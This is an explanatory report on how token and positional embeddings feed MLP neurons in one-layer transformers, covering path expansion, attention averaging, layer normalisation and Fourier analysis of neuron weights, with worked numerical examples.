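# How token and positional embeddings drive MLP neurons in one-layer transformers

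## What does a one-layer transformer compute, and what is an MLP neuron?

A transformer is a neural network that turns each symbol in a sequence into a vector and uses those vectors to compute a score for every symbol that could come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and language models now use a simplified form of it. A one-layer transformer has a single attention layer, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a single multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons. Researchers build one-layer transformers to study how transformers work, not for practical use.

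Each MLP neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs. The model learns one vector for each token and, in most of the models discussed here, one for each position. All variation in a neuron's input comes from these vectors. The question is what function of token and position each neuron receives, and whether a person can read that function from the trained weights without running the model.

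### One input, from token to logit

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Counting restarts from 0 at 113, so 100 and 20 make 7. The input "a b =" consists of three tokens, which are items in the model's vocabulary, and the model gives its answer at the last token.

A token enters as a one-hot vector t, all zeros except for a single 1 that marks which vocabulary item it is. The model multiplies it by the token embedding W_E, a learned matrix with one column per vocabulary item. This product is just the token's column of W_E, so Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, write the step as a column lookup, which requires no arithmetic. Before training, the column for 57 is no more related to the column for 58 than to the column for 3, so any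 order among the number tokens comes from training.

To this vector the model adds a second one, p, which marks the token's place. The vectors p are the columns of the positional embedding W_pos. Counting positions from 0, the vector at position i is

x_i = W_E t_i + p_i

Without the positional term p, as Phuong and Hutter explain, a transformer would treat its input as a "bag of words". This wouldn't matter for addition, but a model doing subtraction couldn't tell a−b from b−a. *How does a toy 2 digit subtraction transformer predict the sign of the output?* describes a one-layer model that needs this distinction, because it reads "a−b=" and has to produce a plus or minus sign before the number. Vaswani and colleagues used fixed sines and cosines for p and got nearly identical results with learned vectors. The addition model uses learned vectors.

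The vector x_i is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which attention and then the MLP add their outputs. In the addition model, x_i has 128 entries.

Next, four attention heads run in parallel. Each head determines how much to take from each position and what to take from it. To determine how much, it computes a query W_Q x_2 at "=" and a key W_K x_i at every position, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and divides by the square root of the head's size. A softmax then exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. These weights, A_0, A_1 and A_2, are the head's attention pattern at "=". A mask stops each position from drawing on later ones, but "=" comes last, so it can draw on all three.

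What the head takes from a position is W_O W_V x_i. The matrix W_V compresses the 128 entries of the stream to 32 and W_O expands them back to 128. Since the two always act together one can multiply them out into a single 128 × 128 matrix, the OV matrix, whose rank is at most 32. Adding up the heads j gives the stream at "=" after attention:

r = x_2 + Σ_j W_O^j W_V^j (A_0^j x_0 + A_1^j x_1 + A_2^j x_2)

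The MLP multiplies r by a matrix W_in, adds a bias b_in, sets every negative entry of the result to zero, and multiplies by W_out to get back to 128 entries, which the model adds to the stream along with a second bias b_out. The zeroing step is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Last, the unembedding W_U turns the stream into 113 logits, one raw score for each possible answer:

logits = W_U (r + W_out ReLU(W_in r + b_in) + b_out)

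One more softmax would turn the logits into probabilities. The largest logit is the model's answer.

Leaving out the biases, the matrices have these sizes:

| Matrix | Rows × columns | Entries in all |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding W_E (113 numbers and "=") | 128 × 114 | 14,592 |
| Positional embedding W_pos | 128 × 3 | 384 |
| W_Q, W_K and W_V, for each of four heads | 32 × 128 | 49,152 |
| W_O, for each of four heads | 128 × 32 | 16,384 |
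| MLP input weights W_in | 512 × 128 | 65,536 |
| MLP output weights W_out | 128 × 512 | 65,536 |
| Unembedding W_U | 113 × 128 | 14,464 |

The model has about 226,000 parameters, 58% of them in the MLP. The MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. The original 2017 transformer used the same ratio, with 2,048 neurons and 512 entries, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives it as typical.

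In this report, vectors are columns and matrices multiply them from the left, as in Phuong and Hutter. We therefore read products from right to left, so W_in W_E applies the embedding first and then the neuron's weights. Vaswani and colleagues write vectors as rows and put the matrix on the right, and much of the literature follows them.

### The neuron

An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of this block. Neuron n has row n of W_in (128 input weights), one entry of b_in, and column n of W_out (128 output weights). Its pre-activation is the dot product of its row of W_in with the stream, plus its bias. Its activation is the ReLU of the pre-activation.

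Suppose a neuron has only three input weights, (1, 3, 4), and no bias. If the stream holds (2, −1, 0.5), the pre-activation is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, and so is the activation. If the middle entry drops to −2, the pre-activation falls to −2 and the activation is 0. The neuron adds its output column, multiplied by the activation, to the stream. It therefore adds nothing when the activation is 0, and a larger activation increases the size of what it adds without changing the direction. Multiplying the output column by W_U gives the neuron's effect on each of the 113 logits.

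Without the ReLU, W_out and W_in would collapse into one 128 × 128 matrix, so there would be no point in speaking of neurons, and the model could not treat one range of a sum differently from another. Many language models instead use GELU, a smoother function that multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU has much the same effect as ReLU, though its output can be slightly negative.

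The ReLU also determines which coordinates are meaningful. If we rotate the residual stream by replacing W_E with R W_E and W_in with W_in Rᵀ, for some rotation matrix R, and adjust the other matrices to match, the model's outputs do not change, because Rᵀ R is the identity. The architecture therefore gives no individual meaning to the entries of the stream. We can't rotate the neurons in the same way, because the ReLU acts on each one separately and a rotation would mix them before the ReLU is applied. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the difference between vectors with and without a privileged basis, and counts only tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations among the vectors that have one. W_E and W_in are therefore hard to interpret on their own. Their product W_in W_E is easier to interpret because it is the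 same under every rotation, its columns correspond to tokens and its rows correspond to neurons.

### What reaches a neuron above "="

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. The MLP works on each position separately, using the same weights at every position; Vaswani and colleagues also describe it as two convolutions of width 1. In the addition model, the MLP also runs at the "a" and "b" positions, but no later attention layer carries the results to "=", where the model gives its answer, so those computations don't affect the answer.

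The token "=" is always in the last position, so x_2 is the same vector for every sum. An MLP neuron at that position therefore gets all its information about a and b through the attention heads.

Nanda and colleagues tested how much each part matters by ablation, which means removing or replacing a piece of the computation and measuring how the model's performance changes. Their measure was loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. The intact model has a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Setting the heads' outputs to zero raises the loss to 24.3, far above the loss of about 4.7 that a model would get by guessing evenly among 113 answers.

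Removing the x_2 term from r raises the loss to 19.1, which is odder because that term holds no information about either number. Presumably the neurons rely on W_in x_2 to shift each pre-activation by a constant, and without that shift the ReLUs activate on the wrong inputs. So the embedding of "=" does drive the neurons, but only in the way a bias does.

At "=", the heads put only 0.1% to 0.4% of their attention on "=" itself, and removing that share does not affect performance. Each head's pattern can therefore be described by a single number, the share of attention on a, with nearly all the rest going to b. When Nanda and colleagues cut the path that carries r to the logits without passing through the MLP, accuracy stayed the same and the loss rose only to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, almost four times its tiny original value. For practical purposes, the answer comes from the 512 neurons, so explaining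 what they receive explains most of how the model adds.

### Where this way of writing a model comes from

The 2017 paper describes attention in a form that is efficient to compute, stacking the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic rewrote it in a form that is easier to understand. They split the large matrix into one block per head, which turns the product into a sum, with each head independently adding its own output to the stream. They separated the attention pattern from the OV matrix for the same reason. They also preferred the name "residual stream" to "embedding" for the running vector because it often holds information about tokens other than the one at its own position. At "=" in the addition model, nearly all the useful information in the vector is about other tokens.

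Their contribution was to use existing mathematics to work out what a trained model does from its weights. The additive stream goes back to highway networks and LSTMs, and they credit earlier work with the same expansion of a transformer into paths.

Their detailed analysis, however, covers only transformers without MLPs. They had made much less progress on MLP layers than on attention heads, and called the omission "a major weakness of our work". By their count, MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An appendix sketches how the method would extend to a one-layer model with an MLP, but reports no results for any particular neuron. In such a model the pre-activations are a linear function of the residual stream, and one can expand them into paths in the same way as the logits. In a follow-up note of February 2023, co-author Chris Olah still called the lack of progress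 on MLPs the paper's biggest weakness. Nanda and colleagues adopted the framework's notation and applied it to a model with 512 neurons, on a task narrow enough for them to finish the analysis.

They also left out layer normalisation, a complication that Elhage and colleagues had set aside. Most transformers use it to rescale the stream before each layer by a factor that depends on the stream's current contents. A product like W_in W_E then describes the neuron's input only up to a scale that varies from one input to the next, whereas the product is exact without layer normalisation.

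### Why so small

In a one-layer transformer, every path from the input to an MLP neuron starts at a token or positional embedding and passes through at most one attention head, so we can list every path. In a deeper model such as GPT-3, which has 96 layers, a neuron's input also includes the outputs of all the neurons in earlier layers.

The small vocabulary matters just as much. Elhage and colleagues said they understood their one-layer models only in the way one understands a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but there are far too many numbers to hold in mind. With about 50,000 tokens, a single table of how each token affects each prediction through one head has about 2.5 billion entries. With 113 numbers, the table of how each number token feeds each of the 512 neurons along one route has 57,856 entries, and one can plot each neuron's row as a curve over the numbers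 from 0 to 112. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so a researcher can compute every neuron's activation on every input, about 6.5 million values, and check a claim about what a neuron responds to completely. In a language model, such claims rest on samples of text, and a neuron that looks simple on the sample may respond differently to other text.

Modular addition has little in common with anything people want a language model for. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a single circuit solves their task while larger models use many more and larger ones, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work. Elhage and colleagues found heads in large models that resemble those in their toy models, but they made no comparable claim about neurons, which were much harder to interpret in practice than the theory had led them to hope. It seems safest to use the toy models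 to find out where a method fails, since its results can be checked against the full answer.

There is already reason to expect some failures, because a large weight need not be useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 Anthropic study, applies the same kind of expansion to a one-layer model of real text with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The largest weight on the direct route from the token "IN" to the next-token scores is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

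In the addition model, the attention softmax and the MLP's ReLU prevent us from reading the embeddings' effects entirely from the weights. The ReLU doesn't affect a neuron's input because it is applied after the weighted sum, but the softmax comes earlier and does affect it. For any fixed attention pattern, the input is a sum of table lookups, one for each token and position. However, the pattern changes with a and b, and no table of token weights includes that change.

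## By what paths do the embeddings reach a neuron?

Take one neuron, and write w for its row of W_in and b for its bias. Its pre-activation is z = w r + b, where r is the residual stream after attention. The stream is a sum of embeddings, some of which have passed through a head's OV matrix, so we can multiply w into each piece separately. For a neuron at position q this gives

z = w W_E t_q + w p_q + Σ_j Σ_i A_i^j (w W_O^j W_V^j W_E t_i + w W_O^j W_V^j p_i) + b

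where j runs over the heads and i over the positions that q can draw on. Nothing here is approximate, since all we have done is multiply out the brackets.

The first two terms are the direct path, by which the current token and its position reach the neuron without going through attention. The terms inside the double sum are the attention path. In each of them, a head's OV matrix transforms a token or position vector from somewhere in the sequence, and the result is weighted by A_i^j, the head's attention to that position.

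The product w W_E lists the neuron's token-to-neuron weights along the direct path, one per vocabulary item, and t_q selects one of them. Each head j has another list, w W_O^j W_V^j W_E. Replacing W_E with W_pos gives the position-to-neuron weights, one per position. For the whole layer, the direct-path tables are W_in W_E and W_in W_pos, and the tables for head j are W_in W_O^j W_V^j W_E and W_in W_O^j W_V^j W_pos.

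The token half of this formula comes from Elhage and colleagues, who wrote it for a one-layer model without biases or layer normalisation. It has no position terms because their models add position vectors only when a head computes its queries and keys, so position can influence where a head attends but never enters the residual stream. They also remark that the direct path can be counted as an extra head that attends only to its own position and has the identity as its OV matrix. A neuron then looks a lot like one in a convolutional network, except that it has one table of weights for each head instead of one for each relative position, and the attention pattern determines which positions each table applies to.

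In the modular addition model, each neuron's input at "=" has 27 terms: two on the direct path, 24 on the attention path (a token term and a position term for each of three positions in each of four heads) and the bias. On the attention path, each head's OV matrix has rank at most 32, so the 512 curves over the numbers in that head's table are all linear combinations of at most 32 underlying curves.

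### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions. The token embeddings are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the positional embeddings are p1 = (0.5, 0) and p2 = (0, 0.5). The single head's OV matrix is 0.5 times the identity, so the head halves whatever it copies. The neuron has weights (2, −0.5) and bias −0.5. We want its pre-activation at position 2 for the input sequence A B.

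The neuron's weights give 2 for A, −0.5 for B, 1 for p1 and −0.25 for p2. On the attention path, the OV matrix halves each of these values, and the attention pattern then scales them.

| Term | Before scaling by attention | Attention 0.75 / 0.25 | Attention 1 / 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, token B | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Direct, position 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Attention, token A at position 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
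| Attention, position 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Attention, token B at position 2 | −0.25 | −0.0625 | 0 |
| Attention, position 2 | −0.125 | −0.03125 | 0 |
| Bias | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Pre-activation** | | **−0.21875** | **0.25** |
| Activation (ReLU) | | 0 | 0.25 |

The neuron is off when position 1 gets three quarters of the attention and on when position 1 gets all of it, even though the tokens, positions and weights are the same in both cases. If α is the share of attention on position 1, the pre-activation is 1.875α − 1.625, so the neuron switches on once α passes 13/15, or about 0.87.

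B and position 2 each appear twice in the table, once on each path. Reading only one entry can be misleading. For example, in one unit of the 2026 model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the variation in the position inputs from the two paths mostly cancels, so their sum is nearly constant.

### What the weights fix and what the context changes

The "before scaling" column depends only on the trained weights, so one can compute it once and reuse it for every input that contains those tokens and positions. The model computes the attention pattern anew for each sequence.

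*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) shows in diagrams that the whole attention block becomes linear once we hold the attention pattern fixed. Elhage and colleagues suggest doing this by running the model twice on a sequence, recording the attention patterns in the first run and reusing them in the second. This gives an exact breakdown of every neuron's input on that sequence. We can't use it to predict what would happen if we swapped a token, because in the real model the swap would also change the pattern.

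The embeddings therefore also influence a neuron by setting the attention pattern, an effect the sum doesn't show. In the addition model, the query at "=" is always the same, so, as Nanda and colleagues show, each head gives each number a fixed score C, and the share of attention on a is σ(C[a] − C[b]), where σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x). The score differences run from roughly −5 to 5, so a head's share on a can be anywhere from under 1% to over 99%, depending on the two numbers being added.

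The position terms also vary, even though the position vectors are the same in every sum. Let u_0 and u_1 be what a neuron would receive through one head if that head put all its attention on the first or second number position, respectively. If we ignore the tiny share of attention on "=", the position terms from that head add up to u_1 + A_0(u_0 − u_1). Unless u_0 and u_1 are equal, this total varies with A_0, which depends on both numbers.

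The direct path, w W_E t_2 + w p_2, gives each neuron a constant, since "=" always comes last. The column of W_in W_E for 57 describes how that token affects neurons at its own position, but the model never uses it at "=". For the neurons that produce the answer, the relevant tables to plot are the four of the form W_in W_O W_V W_E. The two kinds of table may well look alike, since both contain W_E, but one can't assume that they do, because an OV matrix can shrink, flip or delete any part of an embedding. In a language model the last token varies, so the direct table is used at every position.

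### Holding attention at its average

A recorded pattern is good for one input only. To get a single curve per neuron, a researcher can replace each A_i^j with its average over all inputs, written Ā_i^j. The weight of token t at position i is then

Σ_j Ā_i^j w W_O^j W_V^j W_E t

which depends on nothing but the token and where it stands. In the addition model, each head's share on a averages about one half, by the symmetry between a and b. A neuron's input becomes T[a] + T[b] plus a constant, where T is half the sum of the four heads' lists.

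This is an approximation, and we can write down what it leaves out. Let v_0 and v_1 be everything that one head would pass to the neuron from the a and b positions at full attention. If the share on a is ½ + δ, the head contributes

(½ + δ)v_0 + (½ − δ)v_1 = ½(v_0 + v_1) + δ(v_0 − v_1)

Averaging keeps the first part and drops the second. Because δ depends on both a and b, the dropped part contains products of a function of a and a function of b. No choice of T makes T[a] + T[b] equal to such a product.

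How much this matters varies between the heads of the same model. Nanda and colleagues found that heads 1 and 3 (counting from 0) have nearly identical OV outputs and nearly opposite attention patterns, so their shares on a add up to almost exactly 1. The δ terms therefore cancel when we add the two heads together, and averaging is almost exact for the pair, although it would be badly wrong for either head alone. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embeddings small and the model uses these two heads to enlarge them. The δ terms do not cancel in heads 0 and 2. They think the varying attention is useful there, because multiplying it by what the head copies gives the products of a and b that modular addition needs. Averaging would remove those products and leave the MLP to make up for them.

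In one experiment, they replaced each sigmoid with the best-fitting straight line, and the loss fell slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷. This shows that the attention pattern has a simple form. It doesn't show that the pattern can stay constant, as averaging assumes, because the straight line still lets the attention vary with a and b.

Using average attention can also misstate how often and how strongly a neuron fires, as the worked example shows. Suppose the two attention patterns in the table are equally common. The average share on position 1 is then 0.875, and the approximate pre-activation is 0.015625. This equals the mean of the two true pre-activations, −0.21875 and 0.25, because the source tokens stay the same. But under the approximation the neuron is always slightly on, with an activation of 0.015625, while the real neuron is off half the time and has an average activation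 of 0.125. If the tokens change too, even the mean pre-activation can be wrong, because a head may attend more to the tokens that excite the neuron.

With equal average shares, the approximation also loses the order of a and b. T[a] + T[b] stays the same when a and b are swapped, and with fixed attention the position terms are constants, so they are the same for both orders. This doesn't matter for addition, but in a subtraction model, at least one head would need unequal average shares for the approximation to be useful in predicting the sign of the answer.

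I would therefore check a curve made with average attention against the full model's pre-activations before relying on it. Some researchers have built modular addition models with constant attention, and for those models averaging the attention introduces no error.

### Token and position terms have no separate level

If we add any vector c to every token embedding and subtract it from every positional embedding, each x_i = W_E t_i + p_i stays the same, and so does everything the model computes from it. But every token-to-neuron weight changes by w c, and every position-to-neuron weight by −w c.

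In the worked example, setting c = (0.5, 0) changes token B to (0.5, 1) and position 2 to (−0.5, 0.5). The direct token term for B goes from −0.5 to +0.5, and the direct position term goes from −0.25 to −1.25, so their sum is still −0.75. Because the sign of B's term depends on c, whether B excites or inhibits this neuron along the direct path is undefined. A excites it by 2.5 more than B does for any c, because c cancels in the difference between two tokens.

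The same goes for a curve over the numbers. Its shape, such as the slope of a line or the amplitude and frequency of a wave, is meaningful, but its vertical level depends on how we divide constants among the terms. The point where the curve crosses zero is therefore meaningful only after we add the position terms, the rest of the constant input and the bias.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose a convention for separating token and positional embeddings. They trained 151 one-layer models, with attention but no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Before interpreting the weights, they moved the average of the four positional vectors into every token embedding, which leaves the sum of the two embeddings unchanged. The remaining positional vectors average to zero, so they represent only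 how the positions differ. Under this convention, the positional terms that the head carries to the output were negligible. Under a different split, they could have looked large because they would have included a vector common to all four positions.

The addition model has even more freedom. Numbers occur only in the first two positions and "=" only in the third, so we can add one vector to every number embedding and subtract it from p_0 and p_1, and do the same with a different vector for "=" and p_2. It is therefore also meaningless to compare a neuron's weight for "=" with its weight for a number. The natural average to move into the number embeddings is that of p_0 and p_1 alone.

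All this assumes that the unembedding is a separate matrix, as it is in the addition model. In models that reuse the token embedding as the unembedding, the shift would add the same amount to every logit. This would change the logits but not the model's probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

### What layer normalisation does to the sum

In many transformers, the MLP takes a layer-normalised copy of the stream as input. Layer normalisation computes (x − μ)/s, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of the vector x, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain γ and adds a learned offset β.

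Most of this does no harm to the path expansion. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, which removes the part of x that is equal in every entry, so we can build it into w. The gain goes into w as well, and the offset goes into the bias. Writing w′ and b′ for the adjusted weights and bias, we get

z = (w′ r)/s(r) + b′

Only the division by s remains. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that no adjustment of neighbouring weights can absorb it, because s depends on the stream. Every term on every path is scaled by 1/s, and every token that contributes to the stream affects s.

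We can see this in the worked example by applying RMSNorm, a variant that skips the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries, just before the MLP, with no gain. (Full layer normalisation would be uninformative here because it turns any stream with two unequal entries into 1 and −1, in some order.) With attention 0.75/0.25, the stream is (0.5625, 1.6875) and its root mean square is about 1.26. With all attention on position 1, the stream is (0.75, 1.5) and its root mean square is about 1.19. The direct token term for B was −0.5 in both columns of the table, but it now depends on attention, at about −0.40 in the first case and −0.42 in the second.

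Elhage and colleagues, whose models use layer normalisation, treat the division as a variable reweighting of all the paths that pass through it. Within a single input, the terms keep their relative sizes, so it is still clear which token contributed most. Comparing a term across inputs is harder because s varies. The bias adds to the difficulty because it is not divided by s, so the sum of the other terms before division must exceed a threshold that changes with s.

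Normalisation before the attention layer complicates the analysis further. Elhage and colleagues handle it by normalising every token embedding in advance, which works because their stream contains no position vectors. If the model adds position vectors to the stream, s depends on both the token and the position. One can still normalise each token-position pair in advance, which would give 227 vectors in the addition model, but the result no longer splits into a token term plus a position term.

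A common shortcut is to treat s as a constant. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers. They estimated each attention head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token in two ways: by deleting the head's output and recomputing the final normalisation, and by keeping s at its recorded value. The two estimates differed on average by 49% of the size of the effect, with a 95% interval of 30% to 66%. This figure doesn't carry over to neurons, because it concerns the normalisation before the logits rather than the one before an MLP, but it shows that the shortcut can cause large errors. Using the recorded s correctly shows what each part added on a given input, but it poorly predicts what would happen without that part.

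For these reasons, researchers leave normalisation out of toy models. Its main purpose is to keep training stable, and small models can do without it. Nanda and colleagues omitted it, and the 2026 language model omits biases too, which makes every path in it a fixed product of matrices. Baroni and colleagues doubt that larger language models would train well from scratch without normalisation, but they found that it can be removed afterwards. They replaced the division by s with division by a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. On a filtered set of test text, the altered GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a loss about 0.03 higher than the original's. In the altered GPT-2 Small, the 49% error fell to zero because the last step is linear.

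This result makes the omission seem less artificial, at least for models like GPT-2. However, a gap in loss remained even after longer fine-tuning, and the altered models are not internally identical to the originals.

### Why the sum stops at the ReLU

The seven terms in the worked example add up to the pre-activation, but they do not give a useful breakdown of the activation, because the ReLU of a sum is generally not the sum of the ReLUs.

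In the case where all attention is on position 1, the activation is 0.25. Deleting the term for token A, which is 1, lowers the pre-activation to −0.75, and deleting the term for position 1, which is 0.5, lowers it to −0.25. Either deletion reduces the activation to 0, so each term seems to account for the entire activation, although one is twice the size of the other. In the case where the neuron is off, deleting the term for A leaves the activation at 0. Deleting the direct term for B, which is −0.5, raises the pre-activation by 0.5 but the activation only from 0 to 0.28125, because the first part of the increase brings the neuron up to its threshold.

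GELU is smoother than ReLU but has the same problem, and Elhage and colleagues say this is why they could not expand paths through an MLP as they had through attention. Everything after the nonlinearity is linear again, so a path from an embedding through a neuron to a logit consists of two tables that we can't multiply together because there is a ReLU between them.

One way around this is to treat the ReLU as multiplication by 1 for neurons that are active on a given input and by 0 for the rest, but this gives no credit to the terms that feed an inactive neuron, including the negative terms that keep it off. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* avoids this problem for the units of its substitute MLP by removing one input at a time and recomputing the activation in full. In the worked example, removing B's direct term raises the activation by 0.28125 in one context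 and by 0.5 in the other, though the term contributes −0.5 to the pre-activation in both.

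## How is a line or a wave found in the weights, and how is the finding tested?

In a model of arithmetic, a neuron's weights from the number tokens along a given path are a function of the number, and finding the shape of that function is mostly curve fitting. An analyst chooses a path, such as the one through head 0, and multiplies its matrices to get W_in W_O W_V W_E. The analyst then takes one neuron's row, drops the entries for "=" and any other non-number token, and plots the rest in numerical order. After fitting a straight line and subtracting it, the analyst takes a discrete Fourier transform of the remainder and keeps the few frequencies that account for most of it. The result is a formula with a slope, a constant and a few waves.

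*2 digit subtraction*, a follow-up post on the subtraction model, applies these steps to the weights from each head to each neuron, after fixing a subtle bug in a similar calculation in the previous post. Such bugs are easy to miss because a wrong product of the right shape raises no error and can still give a plausible plot. One check is to hold the attention pattern fixed and swap one earlier token for another. The neuron's pre-activation should then change by the difference between the two tokens' entries, multiplied by the attention and summed over heads.

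### The discrete Fourier transform

Any list of N numbers is a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2 or more whole cycles over the list. The discrete Fourier transform measures how much of each wave the list contains. For entries x_0 to x_{N−1}, it computes

C_k = Σ_n x_n cos(2πkn/N) and S_k = Σ_n x_n sin(2πkn/N)

The power at frequency k is C_k² + S_k², and the powers at all frequencies make up the power spectrum. We need both sums because a wave can start anywhere in its cycle, and its starting point changes C_k and S_k but not the power. Textbooks usually combine the two sums into one complex number, X_k = C_k − iS_k, whose magnitude |X_k| is the square root of the power.

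Suppose a model has eight number tokens, n = 0 to 7, and one neuron's weights for them are 1, 0, 1, 4, 5, 4, 5, 8. The best-fitting line is n, and subtracting it leaves 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1. For a wave that completes k = 2 cycles over the eight tokens, the cosines are 1, 0, −1, 0 and the sines are 0, 1, 0, −1, each repeated once. Multiplying the remainders by the cosines and adding the products gives C_2 = 4. The same calculation with the sines gives S_2 = −4, so the power, C_2² + S_2², is 32. The power is zero at k = 0, 1, 3 and 4, so the weights are a line plus a single two-cycle wave.

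A wave of amplitude A that completes k whole cycles gives |X_k| = AN/2, so this one has amplitude 2√32/8, or about 1.41. That is larger than any entry in the list because no token falls on a crest. A table of transforms from the University of Erlangen uses the same scale, but MIT's lecture *Discrete Fourier Transform 1* (2025) divides by N first, so comparing peak heights between sources requires checking which scale each uses.

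The spectrum stops at N/2 because there is only one value per token, and a wave with N − k cycles passes through the same points as one with k cycles. Nanda and colleagues therefore plot only 56 frequencies for their 113 numbers. They also apply the transform to W_E, which gives 128 curves over the numbers, one per entry of the residual stream, and add up the power across the entries. Rotating the stream doesn't change this total. The total shows which frequencies the embedding makes available, but a later layer may not use all of them. In their model, one of the six strong frequencies in the embedding plays no significant part later on.

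For a quantity that depends on both a and b, such as a neuron's activation, we transform along a and then along b. A function of the form T[a] + T[b] has power only where at least one of the two frequencies is zero. Any power where both are nonzero comes from products of a function of a and a function of b. The two-way transform of the pre-activations therefore shows how much we lose by holding attention at its average.

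Papers report frequencies in different units. Nanda and colleagues count cycles over the whole vocabulary, so their frequency 42 means 42 cycles in 113 numbers, or 0.37 cycles per token. *2 digit subtraction* uses cycles per token, so its main frequencies of 0.33, 0.39 and 0.48 mean 33, 39 and 48 cycles over the numbers 0 to 99. The highest possible frequency in that unit is 0.5, where the wave changes sign at every token.

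Comparing a peak with those in an untrained model helps show whether it could be due to chance. If the weights for 113 numbers are independent Gaussian noise, each of the 56 frequencies has 1.8% of the power on average, but the strongest of the 56 has about 8%. Across 512 independent rows of noise, the strongest peak would have around 17% of its row's power. A peak with half the power of its row is well beyond what chance would give, but one with 10% could easily be noise.

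### Why the line has to go first

Without the line subtraction, the same eight numbers look quite different. The table gives the power at each frequency.

| Frequency k | Wave alone | Line alone | Whole row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 109.3 | 109.3 |
| 2 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 3 | 0 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The largest peak in the whole row is at k = 1, even though there is no wave there. The transform treats the row as one period of a pattern that repeats forever, so a line that climbs from 0 to 7 must drop back to 0 at the next step. Producing that drop requires waves of every frequency.

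We can work out the exact amount. Puckette (2006), in *Fourier series of the elementary waveforms*, avoids pages of algebra by transforming the differences between neighbouring values. For the ramp 0, 1, ..., N−1, each value is 1 more than the one before it, except at the wrap, where the value falls by N − 1. The list of differences is therefore a constant 1 plus a spike of −N at the first token. The constant has no power at any k above 0, and the spike has magnitude N at every k. Taking differences multiplies X_k by 1 − e^(−2πik/N), which has magnitude 2 sin(πk/N). Dividing by this gives, for the ramp,

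|X_k| = N / (2 sin(πk/N))

When k is small compared with N, the sine is close to πk/N. For a ramp whose total height is 1 instead of N, the formula then becomes N/(2πk), the approximation in Puckette's *Sawtooth wave*.

A line has less power at higher frequencies, but its power never reaches zero. Over 100 tokens, a line with slope 1 has as much power at k = 1 as a wave of amplitude 32, and as much at k = 33 as a wave of amplitude 1.16.

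A line can also hide a wave in the spectrum. The row 1, 2, 1, 2, 5, 6, 5, 6 is n plus a two-cycle wave of the same amplitude as before, shifted by one token. The line and the wave cancel at k = 2, so the power there is exactly zero. Subtracting a fitted line brings the wave back, but at only 81% of its true amplitude, because the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.81 instead of 1 and includes part of the wave. *2 digit subtraction* fits the line and the waves together after inspecting the spectra. In this example, fitting them together recovers both exactly.

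Fast waves barely affect the fitted line. Over 100 tokens, a wave with 33 cycles tilts the line by at most 7% of the wave's amplitude from one end to the other. Slow waves are harder to separate from lines, since a straight line explains 61% of the variance of a single sine cycle. I would be wary of any claim that a row contains both a line and a one-cycle wave.

### Why a wave can spread over several frequencies

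A single wave gives a single peak only if it completes a whole number of cycles. In the MIT lecture, a cosine that completes one cycle over 64 samples has one peak and its mirror image, while one that completes one and a half cycles has large coefficients at many frequencies. By my calculation, 79% of the second cosine's power is at k = 1 and k = 2. The cause is again a jump at the edge, where one copy of the repeated pattern ends and the next begins.

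The numbers 0 to 99 have an edge at each end, and there is no particular reason for a subtraction model to learn waves that complete a whole number of cycles across that range. A wave that repeats every three numbers completes 33⅓ cycles, so roughly 68% of its power would appear at 33 cycles and 17% at 34. Arithmetic modulo 113 has no edge, because 0 comes straight after 112. A wave must complete a whole number of cycles to continue from 112 to 0 without a jump. We should therefore expect cleaner peaks in the addition model even if both models learn waves equally well.

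A wave also spreads if its amplitude changes along the number line. If the amplitude rises and falls once over the vocabulary, then

(1 + m cos(2πn/N)) cos(2πkn/N) = cos(2πkn/N) + (m/2) cos(2π(k+1)n/N) + (m/2) cos(2π(k−1)n/N)

so the main peak gets a smaller peak on each side. The author of *2 digit subtraction* found side peaks next to the main ones and fitted them with terms of this kind. The shape of the spread gives some indication of its cause. One slow change in amplitude produces two equal side peaks and nothing further out, whereas a fractional number of cycles usually produces a lopsided pair and a long tail.

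The spectrum is a better guide than the plot to whether a curve is a single wave. For example, a wave at 0.48 cycles per token, cos(2π × 0.48n), equals (−1)ⁿ cos(2π × 0.02n). Its plot looks like a rapid zigzag that swells and shrinks every 25 tokens, but the wave has constant amplitude and a single peak in its spectrum.

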